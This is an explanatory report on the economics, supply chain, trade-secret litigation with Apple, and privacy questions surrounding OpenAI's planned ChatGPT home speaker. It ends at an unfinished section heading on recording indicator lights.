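Someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone has already paid for the microphone, screen and battery. If OpenAI sells its own speaker, it has to pay for the microphone and battery itself and recover the money through the sale price or later revenue. Most products cost their maker little once the warranty ends, but a speaker that relies on a data center costs money every time its owner asks it something.

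### The costs of a $300 speaker

OpenAI has not published its costs, so every figure in this table except the price is an assumption. The price is the bottom of the range Bloomberg reported. We assume the owner keeps the speaker for five years.

| Per speaker | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | $90 | $150 |
| Assembly and testing | $10 | $20 |
| Packaging, shipping and import duties | $10 | $25 |
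| Selling | $10 | $45 |
| Returns and repairs | $10 | $20 |
| Customer support and software updates | $10 | $25 |
| Cloud computing for five years | $91 | $548 |
| Total cost | $231 | $833 |
| Profit or loss at $300 | $69 profit | $533 loss |

The low figure for selling costs covers card fees and running OpenAI's own website. The high figure includes a retailer's 15% share of the price. Returns are expensive because OpenAI couldn't sell a used speaker as new. If one buyer in twelve returned the speaker and each return cost $150, returns would add $12.50 to the cost of each speaker sold.

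The low figure for computing is based on five minutes of conversation a day at 1 cent a minute, and the high one on 15 minutes at 2 cents. Both rates are below the 5 cents a minute that OpenAI charges outside developers for GPT-Live-1. Neither figure includes continuous video, which would cost far more.

Computing accounts for most of the difference between the two columns. A speaker that people use often could therefore lose more money than one they never use. The high figure may be too pessimistic, because computing will probably get cheaper over five years and owners would have asked some of the same questions on their phones anyway. But the table omits work that an agent does without being asked, such as reading the owner's inbox every morning.

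It also leaves out development costs. Dividing the $6.5 billion purchase of io among the first ten million speakers would add $650 to the cost of each. But OpenAI can't get that money back by canceling the product, so it matters more for judging the decision to buy io than for deciding whether to sell the speaker now.

### Earning the money back

A new subscriber at $20 a month brings in $240 a year. Card processors in the United States typically charge 2.9% plus 30 cents per payment, or $10.56 a year, which leaves about $229. Over five years that comes to $1,147, more than twice the loss in the high-cost case.

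In the high-cost case, nearly half of the buyers would have to be new subscribers who stay for all five years, but people who would pay $300 for a ChatGPT speaker are likely to have a subscription already. OpenAI would also have to pay for everything else the new subscribers do with ChatGPT.

Keeping existing subscribers is a more plausible benefit. If 30% of them cancelled each year and owning a speaker cut this to 20%, the average subscription would last 5 years instead of 3.3, which is worth about $380 per buyer. OpenAI would find the effect hard to measure, because its most loyal customers are the most likely to buy a speaker and would cancel less often even without one.

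Shopping and advertising look weaker. Assuming merchants paid OpenAI 2% of each sale, an owner would have to spend $1,000 a year through the speaker to bring in $20. The Information reported in 2018 that only about 2% of Alexa owners had bought anything by voice that year, and that about 90% of those who did hadn't tried again. Amazon disputed the figures. A camera and a better model might help, but people will still want to see products such as shoes before ordering them.

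OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Meta is a generous benchmark for what advertising can earn. 杨 reports that its apps had revenue of $64.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and 3.64 billion daily users, or about $70 per user a year at that rate. A speaker without a screen would probably earn much less, because a spoken advertisement is harder to ignore than a printed one and more likely to make the owner unplug the device.

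### How much OpenAI would save on store commissions

A subscription sold through OpenAI's own device would avoid the commission that Apple and Google charge on in-app purchases. Apple's standard US rate is 30% in a subscription's first year ($72 of the $240) and 15% after that ($36), a reduction it announced in 2016 (Fortune, 2016). Apple's commission covers payment processing. OpenAI would have to pay for that itself, so OpenAI would save about $61 in the first year and $25 in each later year.

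But OpenAI can avoid much of this commission without a device. Since an April 2025 court order, US developers have been able to link to their own websites from iPhone apps and pay Apple nothing on the resulting sales. They still have to offer Apple's payment system, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026).

The zero rate is temporary. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the finding that Apple was in contempt of an earlier order, but ruled that a permanent ban on fees went too far. Once the lower court approves a rate, Apple may charge for what it reasonably costs to support the links. In August 2026 Apple proposed 15% for a subscription's first year and 10% after that (Subscription Insider, *Apple Proposes 15% Year-One Link-Out Fee, 10% on Subscription Renewals*, 2026). Epic Games, which sued Apple, argues for a rate of zero.

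Apple has also taken the contempt finding to the Supreme Court, which will hear arguments on 11 January 2027. If Apple wins, it might go back to its earlier rates for linked purchases, which were 27% in most cases and 12% for subscriptions after the first year.

Apple introduced new App Store rates in the EU on 1 October. It takes 26% of most purchases through its own payment system, 20% if the developer handles the payment inside the app, and 15% if the app links to a website and the sale occurs within seven days of the user tapping the link (Apple, 2026, *Payment options on the App Store in the EU*). The European Commission welcomed the new terms (Lovejoy, 2026, *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU*).

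Google lowered its Google Play fees in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area on 30 June. It now takes 10% of subscriptions, plus 5% if it handles the payment. *Expanded billing choice and lower fees on Google Play* (Feng, 2026) confirms that the 10% also applies when an app sends people to a website.

| How the customer subscribes | Commission in first year | In each later year |
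|---|---|---|
| In an iPhone app, US | $72 | $36 |
| Through a link in an iPhone app, US, now | $0 | $0 |
| Through a link in an iPhone app, US, as Apple proposes | $36 | $24 |
| In an iPhone app, EU | $62.40 | $36 |
| In an iPhone app with the developer's own payment system, EU | $48 | $24 |
| Through a link in an iPhone app, EU | $36 | $24 |
| In an Android app with Google's payment system | $36 | $36 |
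| Through a link in an Android app | $24 | $24 |
| On OpenAI's website, without a link from an app | $0 | $0 |

The amounts here are for a $240 subscription before tax. OpenAI currently pays Apple no commission when an American subscribes through a link on an iPhone, so having its own device would save it nothing on that subscriber. Even if the court accepts Apple's proposal in full, the device would save OpenAI $36 in the first year, much less than the roughly $229 it gets from keeping a subscriber for another year.

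Links don't remove the cost completely, because some people who prefer to pay with a tap give up when an app sends them to a website. But developers seem to be moving payments out of apps. Apple's US commission revenue was down 18% in 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple's US App Store Commission Revenue Down 18% This Year* (2026), though other factors may have contributed.

The device wouldn't always avoid the commission either. An owner who sets up the speaker with a phone could well subscribe in the ChatGPT app, and Apple or Google would then take its usual share. The device also wouldn't save any commission on shopping, because Apple doesn't charge one on physical goods or on services used outside the app, such as concert tickets.

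### What Amazon, Meta and Apple got for their money

Amazon's devices division lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021, according to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2024. The figure covers Echo speakers, Kindle readers, Fire TV and other products. Amazon sold many of its devices at or below cost because it expected owners to spend more in its store. It measured success by "downstream impact", crediting a device with some of what its buyer later spent at Amazon.

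This measure has the same flaw as comparing how often speaker owners and other subscribers cancel. Someone who buys an Echo may already be a heavy Amazon shopper. Echo owners mostly asked for free things, such as timers, music and the weather. Amazon told the newspaper that the division had built several profitable businesses. That may be true of some products, but the division as a whole could still have a huge loss.

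Amazon's spending built the large installed base that it is now upgrading to Alexa+, but led to little voice shopping, which was the original purpose. The investment may still pay off if Alexa+ keeps enough people paying for Prime, but Amazon has not published figures that would show whether this is happening.

Meta has spent even more. Its Reality Labs division lost about $88 billion from 2019 to 2025, judging by the company's annual reports. *Meta Expects Reality Labs Losses to Peak in 2026* puts the 2025 loss at $19.2 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 the division lost $4.03 billion and Meta was cutting a tenth of the division's roughly 15,000 staff.

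Meta's Reality Labs lost $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million in the third quarter of 2026, the latest available, or more than $9 for every dollar of sales. Android Central's *Reality Labs, taxes hit Meta hard in Q3 2025 earnings* reports a loss of $4.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue was also higher then, at $470 million, which UploadVR's *Meta Reality Labs Revenue Up 74%* attributes partly to shops stocking up on headsets. Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027.

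Meta had good reason to want a platform that Apple and Google didn't control. In 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, which makes ads harder to target. Meta estimated that this would reduce its 2022 revenue by around $10 billion. Reality Labs now loses almost twice that each year. Meta has become the leading maker of AI glasses, but they still need a phone, so it has not gained the independence it wanted.

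Meta can keep trying to make hardware work because its other businesses make so much money. Its third-quarter hardware loss was about 15% of what its apps would have earned without a large legal settlement. OpenAI has no comparable profit to draw on. Its losses were widening in August, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

Apple makes money on the hardware itself. In its 2025 fiscal year, it kept 36.8% of revenue from products and 75.4% of revenue from services such as the App Store, after the direct costs of making and delivering them. Apple's strategy aimed to profit from each sale and then sell more to the same customer, and it has worked.

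At Apple's product margin, a $300 speaker would cost about $190 to make and deliver. The comparable costs in the earlier table (parts, assembly, shipping and returns) total $120 to $215, so OpenAI might manage a similar margin on the hardware. The cost of cloud computing could then use up all of that margin. Apple has less of this problem because it runs some of its models on the iPhone, using a chip and a battery that the customer has paid for. OpenAI could do the same with the phone it is reportedly developing, though not easily with a $300 speaker.

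### The memory shortage

The memory shortage began in 2025, when companies building AI data centers started to buy much more memory. Three manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. They shifted production toward the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. It takes about three times as much silicon for the same capacity, which left less for other kinds of memory. In February 2026 the research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 90% to 95% in one quarter.

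How much the shortage hurts OpenAI depends on the product. Suppose that memory cost $3 a gigabyte before the shortage and then tripled in price. A speaker with 2 gigabytes, which is plausible if the large model runs in the cloud, would cost $12 more to make, which can explain only a small part of the $100 increase in its reported price. The same $12 would be a bigger problem for a rival's $100 speaker with as much memory, so the shortage could slightly narrow the price gap between them.

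A phone with 12 gigabytes would cost $72 more. Kuo expects OpenAI's phone to use LPDDR6, a new type of memory that few factories may make at first. A phone that runs models locally might also need more than 12 gigabytes. The memory shortage is therefore a much stronger reason to launch a speaker first than to change the speaker's design.

Getting enough memory may be a harder problem than its price. When memory is scarce, memory makers give priority to customers with long contracts and a record of buying what they said they would. A company that has never sold a phone has neither, so it might have to pay in advance or accept less than it ordered. It could also have its contract manufacturer buy the memory, since companies like Foxconn already buy parts in huge quantities.

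OpenAI is an unusual newcomer because it already deals with memory manufacturers. In October 2025 it announced preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix to supply its data centers, with a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, a large share of world output. These agreements give it some influence when it asks for the much smaller amount of memory needed for phones. But demand from its data centers is also helping to raise the price of its devices.

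### Does the share listing set the schedule?

In June 2026 OpenAI took the first formal step toward selling shares to the public, announcing that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document in which a company describes its business and risks to US regulators. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company had not decided when to list. Investors valued it at $852 billion at the time, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By October it was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal.

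Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that the device could "supercharge the company's prospects" as the listing approaches. Any claim that OpenAI is timing the device to suit the listing is an inference from the company's incentives, and no public filing supports it. The S-1 remains confidential, and the court filings that mention devices don't connect them to the sale of shares.

The delay to OpenAI's listing can't easily explain the device's delay, because the device slipped first. In February 2026, four months before it announced the S-1, OpenAI had already ruled out shipping the device for at least another year. Reports that the listing might slip to 2027 came in late June. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) attributes the possible delay to Altman's hopes for a higher valuation. In September, Altman said the listing had moved to 2027 and called the present an "ill-advised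 moment" to go public, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026).

Direct revenue from the speaker wouldn't matter much to investors. Ten million speakers at $300 would bring in $3 billion, about 0.2% of a $1.4 trillion valuation. Brockman said in November that most of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The device would matter to investors mainly as evidence that OpenAI can keep its consumers when Apple and Google offer them a good free assistant.

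That gives OpenAI a reason to show the speaker before a listing and sell it afterward. A good demonstration would make its story more convincing to investors, while early sales could reveal a high return rate or a loss on every unit. But OpenAI might also want a few months of strong sales before listing, so the same motive could explain almost any schedule.

The listing may have a clearer effect on what executives say. US law limits how a company can promote itself to investors before it sells shares. Ordinary product advertising is allowed, but lawyers tend to worry about excited talk of products that don't exist yet. Stern interviewed Brockman about seven weeks after OpenAI announced the S-1. The timing might partly explain why he was so vague, though OpenAI has been vague about its hardware since 2025.

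OpenAI must publish the S-1 at least 15 days before it formally presents the shares to investors. Companies usually disclose large purchase commitments in an S-1, so an order for parts for millions of speakers or phones could appear in the filing before OpenAI announces the product.

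## Staff, suppliers and lawsuits in building OpenAI's hardware

Before OpenAI can order parts for millions of speakers, it needs a design that a factory can build repeatedly at a reasonable cost. Experience with language models is little help with this. Engineers can often fix a software mistake with an update the same day, but a company has to recall speakers whose batteries swell.

OpenAI hired hundreds of people from Apple, many of whom know how to build hardware, and went to some of Apple's suppliers. Apple says OpenAI also stole its trade secrets. OpenAI denies this, and no court has ruled on the claim.

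### What a software company lacks

A speaker starts as a sketch and some working electronics on a bench. Product engineers have to fit the battery, circuit boards, microphones and antennas into the case without letting them overheat or interfere with each other. They usually build a few dozen units to check the design, then a few hundred to test against drops, heat and wear, and then a batch on the production line. Each round can take months, and a failure in the last one may mean remaking the steel molds that shape the parts.

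Making the case look good is a separate skill. Suppose a metal case goes through eight finishing steps, such as blasting, polishing and coloring, and 97% of cases pass each step. Only 78% (0.97⁸) are good at the end. If each case costs $20 to make and finish, the rejects add about $5.50 to the cost of each good one. If 99.5% pass each step, the rejects add about 80 cents. With these illustrative numbers, the difference over ten million speakers would be about $47 million.

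A newcomer also needs suppliers that have machines free and will reserve them for a customer with no track record in hardware. Apple often designs the machines in its suppliers' factories and restricts their use, so a supplier with spare capacity may be unable to offer its best equipment to other customers.

In its complaint against OpenAI, Apple (2026) lists as secret its circuit designs, metal alloys and finishes, test data, battery specifications and the names of specialist suppliers. A newcomer would lack most of this information. Apple also includes its knowledge of approaches it tried and rejected. For example, an engineer who remembers that a certain coating peels after a year could save a new employer a year of testing without taking any documents.

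### Hiring Apple's people and using its suppliers

Apple says more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that they joined for the chance to work on new devices and for better salaries and stock options. OpenAI's hardware team had more than 400 people in July, so former Apple employees may make up most of it, though some of those former employees probably work on software or AI.

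Hiring former Apple employees was legal, because California generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley makes the same point in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), but adds that OpenAI has a problem if employees took confidential documents and the company is using them.

Apple's complaint cites press reports that in 2025 OpenAI announced a partnership with Foxconn and engaged Luxshare and Goertek for components. All three also work for Apple. Sharing suppliers is normal in consumer electronics, and it gives a newcomer experienced workers as well as factory space. OpenAI wants its own devices partly to depend less on Apple, but it is building them with people Apple trained and companies that have good reason to keep Apple happy.

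### Apple's claims

Apple sued OpenAI, io Products, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, but not Jony Ive, in federal court in California on 10 July 2026. Four of its six claims accuse all four defendants of misappropriating trade secrets. The other two accuse Tan and Liu of breaking the confidentiality agreements they signed as Apple employees.

The allegations against Liu are the most detailed. Liu, an electrical engineer, left for OpenAI in January 2026 after eight years at Apple and allegedly kept a work laptop. In February, Liu found that Apple's file storage was still accessible and told a colleague still at Apple that this was "so funny". Apple says that Liu then downloaded dozens of files over several weeks, including a compilation of more than a thousand pages and a presentation on making and testing circuit boards. Liu also allegedly coached the colleague on copying files without attracting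 the security team's attention. OpenAI later hired the colleague.

Tan allegedly used Apple's internal code names to ask job candidates about unreleased products, and told candidates to bring "Actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell". Some of this could be harmless, since anyone can buy an iPhone already on sale and take out its battery, but a part from an unreleased phone might be secret. Apple mostly doesn't specify which kind the candidates brought.

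Apple also makes two allegations about suppliers. It says OpenAI or io had one of Apple's partners use a secret metal-finishing process, and misled the partner into believing that Apple had agreed. OpenAI also allegedly asked a supplier that works on batteries about confidential components, using terms that only an insider would know. The finishing claim could have the most direct effect on a product, since OpenAI's first speaker reportedly has a metal case. But Apple doesn't name the partner, give a date or say how it found out.

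Forlini (2026) notes in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* that Apple backs its allegations against Liu and Tan with messages, while its claims against OpenAI as a whole are broader. One likely reason is that Apple can search its own laptops and servers but not OpenAI's.

Apple is asking the court to bar the defendants from possessing, using or disclosing its secrets and to make them return its property. It also wants damages, compensation for any unjust gains, and legal fees. If a defendant took secrets willfully and maliciously, the law allows a court to add a penalty of up to twice the damages.

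### The legal test for a trade secret

Apple is suing under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law from 2016. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Apple has to prove three things:

1. *It had a trade secret.* The owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect the information, which must be valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.
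2. *The defendants misappropriated it.* They must have acquired it by improper means, or disclosed or used it without permission.
3. *This caused or threatened harm.*

Improper acquisition is enough for the second part, so Apple could win against Liu without showing that any file influenced an OpenAI product. However, the law allows companies to work something out independently or learn it by taking apart a product they bought.

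Separating a trade secret from an engineer's general skill is harder. Knowing that a coating peels, for example, could be a secret if it came from Apple's own tests, but not if it's common knowledge in the trade. Lowenstein Sandler expects OpenAI to argue that some of what Apple claims as secret is the expertise of Apple's former employees or the suppliers' own abilities.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI gave its fullest public answer on 3 August in a post called *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026). The company said that it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets, and that Tan has always told the team not to use other companies' confidential information. It also published some texts and emails.

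The texts show Liu's former colleagues asking for help with their work after Liu left Apple. In March, for example, one of them asked about a component, and Liu suggested a folder to look in. Someone else on the thread called this "highly irregular" and asked to leave the conversation. The texts support OpenAI's claim that Apple employees sought Liu's help, but they don't explain Liu's discovery of the open file storage, which Apple dates to around 9 February. The nearest requests in the published texts are from 27 January and 14 February. The texts also don't explain the alleged advice about the security team.

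The emails concern Apple's claim that it wrote to OpenAI in February and got no response. OpenAI says Apple's outside lawyer emailed the wrong person after confusing two Asian surnames. The emails only partly support OpenAI's account. The lawyer's first message asked OpenAI's general counsel to discuss a letter, with a subject line about former Apple employees keeping confidential information. The second thanked the general counsel for a phone call that never happened. The lawyer later explained that the second message was meant for one of those former employees, but did not say the same of the first. OpenAI therefore seems to have received some warning, though it says Apple never raised the specific allegations in the lawsuit. OpenAI's post did not address the metal-finishing allegation.

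On 5 August OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that Apple had never properly identified what counts as a protectable secret, according to MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Apple replied that this defense relied on "distortion, speculation, and improper extrinsic evidence". Extrinsic evidence is material from outside the complaint. Judges mostly set it aside when deciding whether to dismiss a case, because they assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

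OpenAI also blames Apple's security, saying in a 31 August filing that Apple "cannot use its own sloppy procedures to blame others for its own mess", as quoted in Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here*. If Apple often leaves former employees with access to its files, as OpenAI claims, a court might decide that Apple fails the first part of the legal test because its protection was not reasonable. Apple says that Liu exploited a rare bug, which it fixed quickly, and that the few other people affected don't appear to have taken anything. Reasonable protection doesn't have to be perfect, so a single bug probably wouldn't defeat Apple's case, though repeated lapses might.

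OpenAI also argues that Apple is trying to discourage Apple employees from leaving. Within a week of suing, Apple sent personal legal letters to dozens of OpenAI employees, according to The Irish Times' *Apple targets dozens of OpenAI employees with legal letters* (2026). The letters may well have frightened Apple employees who were thinking of leaving, but they would also be a sensible step for a company that believed its files were missing.

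### OpenAI accuses Apple in return

On 14 October OpenAI told the court that someone who had moved from Apple to OpenAI and then back again had sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, Claims Journal reports. The files concerned at least one device that is not yet on sale, and included pictures of the hardware, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information. OpenAI also said that the person had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. It asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims.

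Apple answered that it has policies against using former employers' confidential information, that it had found no evidence for the allegation, and that OpenAI was trying to distract from the evidence against its own staff. OpenAI gave much the same defense in August, and a policy and a denial should carry the same weight for both companies.

The accusation also makes one of OpenAI's positions a little awkward, because OpenAI is now asking the court to take seriously the loss of manufacturing data and supplier information, which are among the things Apple says it lost.

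### The request for an injunction

On 3 August, Apple requested a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. It argued that OpenAI was building more of Apple's information into its designs every day and that this would be increasingly hard to undo. To get the injunction, Apple has to show that it will probably win the case, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and that fairness and the public interest favor the order.

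Apple had offered not to request a preliminary injunction if OpenAI met five demands. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit*, OpenAI agreed to stop any access to, use of, or disclosure of Apple's information and to preserve evidence. The companies could not agree on forensic inspections of devices and accounts or on a search of OpenAI's systems for Apple's information, so their dispute over the injunction is largely about who verifies OpenAI's compliance.

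On 31 August Apple told the court that OpenAI was destroying evidence. On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to produce some documents faster and called Apple's concerns about preserving some of the evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026) reports that the ruling also gave Apple access to testimony from OpenAI employees.

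At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information. He was more doubtful about inspecting every device and repository that contained Apple's secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, said Apple would inspect only a small number of employees, because OpenAI had "a few bad apples", not 400.

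OpenAI also voluntarily agreed not to use the disputed material during the lawsuit (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*). It will collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*). These are exact copies of a device's storage and sometimes include deleted files. The images preserve evidence, but making them doesn't by itself entitle Apple to read them.

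In late October the court ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). As of 6 December, there was no report that Davila had ruled on the injunction or on OpenAI's motion to dismiss. OpenAI's promise may have made the injunction less urgent.

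Davila's remark suggests that Apple will probably get some kind of court order. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI stole anything, because a judge can fairly easily forbid a company to do something it says it isn't doing.

### What an injunction could and could not stop

The Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't let a court prevent people from taking a job. A court can restrict what they do in the job only with evidence that they threaten to misuse a secret, not just knowledge of one. An injunction must also describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, so Apple will probably have to be more specific about its secrets than it was in the public complaint.

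| What OpenAI might do | Could an injunction stop it? |
|---|---|
| Use the files Liu allegedly downloaded | Yes |
| Have a supplier carry out Apple's finishing process | Yes, if Apple shows that the process is secret |
| Buy a different finish from the same supplier | Probably not, unless it requires equipment reserved for Apple |
| Have a former Apple engineer design a battery | Only with evidence that the engineer threatens to misuse a secret |
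| Employ more than 400 former Apple staff | No |
| Take apart an iPhone bought in a shop | No |

Apple has not specifically asked the court to ban OpenAI's devices, but the law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks a broad order could still force OpenAI to pause, rework or abandon parts of its hardware program. For example, if the speaker's casing depends on the disputed finishing process, OpenAI would need to find and test another finish, which could easily take months. OpenAI has said only that the device won't ship before the end of February 2027. If OpenAI is right that it uses none of Apple's secrets, an injunction would change little about the speaker.

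Even then, the case could slow the work. Former Apple engineers may avoid a good solution because it resembles their work there, or wait for a lawyer to approve it. OpenAI also has to keep records of where its designs came from, though a careful company would probably do so anyway after hiring so many people from one competitor.

### The iyO case

OpenAI faces a separate lawsuit from iyO, a startup that makes a device worn in the ear. iyO sued in June 2025, soon after Altman and Ive announced io, because the two names sound alike. Judge Trina Thompson temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name that month, and an appeals court upheld the order in December. On 23 April 2026, Thompson replaced it with a preliminary injunction after finding that iyO would probably prove trademark infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026).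 The injunction covers any confusingly similar name, but it had little effect on OpenAI because the company had already dropped "io".

iyO's newer claims could be more serious. On 13 March 2026 it added accusations of trade-secret theft against OpenAI, its co-defendants and Tan, MacTech reports. OpenAI can rename a device much more easily than it can redesign one. But OpenAI says its first device isn't wearable, so secrets about an earpiece would probably matter more for a later product. Tan now has to defend against two trade-secret cases while leading the work on OpenAI's first device.

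## Privacy and emotional reliance

To use OpenAI's speaker, people have to accept its camera and microphones in their homes. The owner can read a privacy policy and decide, but children, dinner guests and cleaners usually have no choice. OpenAI also reportedly wants the speaker to be a "humanlike" companion, which may lead people to tell it things they would never type into a search engine.

### What happens to a recording

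When an Echo detects its wake word, it starts sending audio to Amazon, including a fraction of a second from before the word, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. Joining Alexa+ turns on a mode that lets people keep talking without repeating the wake word.

Devices sometimes wake by mistake. Dubois and colleagues (2020) played television shows to smart speakers and observed up to about one false activation an hour. Amazon runs a second check in the cloud to catch such errors, according to its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, but by then the device has already sent some audio out of the home. Meta's glasses may wake by mistake less often because their microphones favor the wearer's voice. Hamburg's data protection authority took a first-generation pair apart and found that false activations were rare, according to PPC Land (2026).

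Some Echo speakers could handle requests without sending the recording to Amazon until 28 March 2025, when Amazon ended that option, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*.

Meta's rules for photos taken with its glasses depend on why the wearer took them. A photo taken for the wearer's gallery stays on their device unless they share it or turn on cloud storage, which keeps it on Meta's servers for 30 days. When the wearer asks the assistant about something in view, the glasses take a photo that never appears in the gallery. Meta stores that photo, and contractors may review and label it to train Meta's models, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2026) describes these features as using AI "in the moment", which could easily give the impression that Meta doesn't keep the photos.

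For voice data, the companies differ mainly in how long they keep recordings and how easily an owner can opt out. The table compares Amazon's policy with Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) and Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*.

| | Meta's glasses | Alexa+ | Gemini for Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a recording | Wake word, touchpad, or a few set commands | Wake word or button, then follow-up requests | Wake word or touch |
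| How long the company keeps it | Up to one year | Until the owner deletes it | 18 months by default |
| Other choices | Delete by hand; EU owners can refuse storage | 3 or 18 months, or no recordings | 3 or 36 months, no limit, or off |
| Do people review it? | Yes | Yes, an "extremely small sample" | Not covered in the Home History policy |
| Does it train AI models? | Yes | Yes | Yes, while Home History is on |

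These privacy choices are weaker than they look. If an Alexa owner chooses not to save recordings, Amazon still keeps written transcripts for 30 days. Amazon may also keep using a model trained on someone's data after that person deletes it. The Hamburg authority found that deleting the chat history in Meta's app left the same questions in a separate voice log, in a different menu. Google (2026) says human reviewers see some data from the Gemini app, though this statement is not specifically about its home devices.

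Human review has caused Meta the most embarrassment. In March 2026, *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a BBC report that outsourced workers had seen deeply personal footage while labeling it. Meta told Engadget that it filters such material to protect people's privacy, but a filter that worked on 99.9% of a million images would still miss a thousand.

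Google handles home video more cautiously. It trains on an owner's security footage only if the owner chooses to "lend" it, according to *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room*, a review of Gemini's camera features. But subscribers can search the footage by typing a question, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*. This makes it easier to monitor visitors. Few parents would watch eight hours of video to check on a babysitter, but many might ask how long the babysitter was on the phone.

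OpenAI has not published a privacy policy for its planned devices or said whether a camera would run continuously, what data would stay on the device, or whether recordings would train its models. The only mention of clear privacy signals in Brockman's July interview came from ChatGPT. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, relays Bloomberg's report that the speaker would use GPT-Live, which runs in data centers, so the speaker would have to send conversations outside the home.

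OpenAI already trains on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and it might treat conversations with the speaker the same way. Even if it adopted a strict privacy policy, a court could still order it to keep data. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence. The obligation to preserve new chats ended that September.

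### People who never agreed

CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium from the privacy authorities of the G7 countries, notes that getting consent from people in the background can be practically impossible. European privacy law exempts purely personal or household activity, so a grandparent can film a birthday party without asking each guest for consent. The exemption generally ends when someone posts the recording publicly.

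The Hamburg authority interprets the exemption narrowly. In a 53-page report dated 10 September 2026, it compares a commuter wearing AI glasses to someone with a body camera. Such a wearer would need a legal basis for recording a recognizable stranger, and the report considers two:

- *Consent.* The stranger would have to know who is recording and why before the recording starts. A small light doesn't explain that, so the wearer would have to announce it or wear a sign.
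- *Legitimate interest.* The wearer would need a real interest, recording would have to be necessary, and the interest would have to outweigh the stranger's rights. The authority thinks the stranger would usually win because the glasses record so discreetly.

If the wearer hasn't opted out of AI training, the household exemption does not apply at all, because the data then also serves Meta's purposes. In 2025, a Cologne court allowed Meta to train AI on adult users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The Hamburg report argues that those users had accounts, chose to publish and could object, and that none of this is true of a passer-by.

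The report is a regulator's opinion, and a court could disagree. Under EU rules, Ireland's authority, not Hamburg's, is Meta's lead privacy regulator. Still, Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, has said an outright ban on smart glasses is possible, according to UC Today's *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe*.

The exemption would probably protect the owner of an OpenAI speaker at home better than it protects a commuter wearing smart glasses. It would not protect OpenAI, which would still need a legal basis for using a guest's voice. In the United States, about a dozen states require everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording, and most others require only one participant to agree. A speaker that listens after its owner has left the room could be a problem under either rule, because it may be recording a conversation in which no one has agreed.

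Studies of bystanders are mostly small. For a 2014 paper, Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno interviewed 31 people in cafés about a nearby pair of augmented-reality glasses. Most were indifferent or negative, and some wanted the wearer to ask permission before recording. For a 2024 study, Bhardwaj and colleagues had 15 people keep diaries about camera glasses. The wearers thought the recording indicators were ineffective and found it a burden to protect other people's privacy themselves.

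Bernd and colleagues interviewed 25 American childcare workers about home cameras for a 2022 paper. The workers' views depended heavily on what employers did with the footage, and some found it hard to set conditions because the employer had more power. These studies help explain why people object, but their samples are too small to estimate how many do.

### Whether people notice the light

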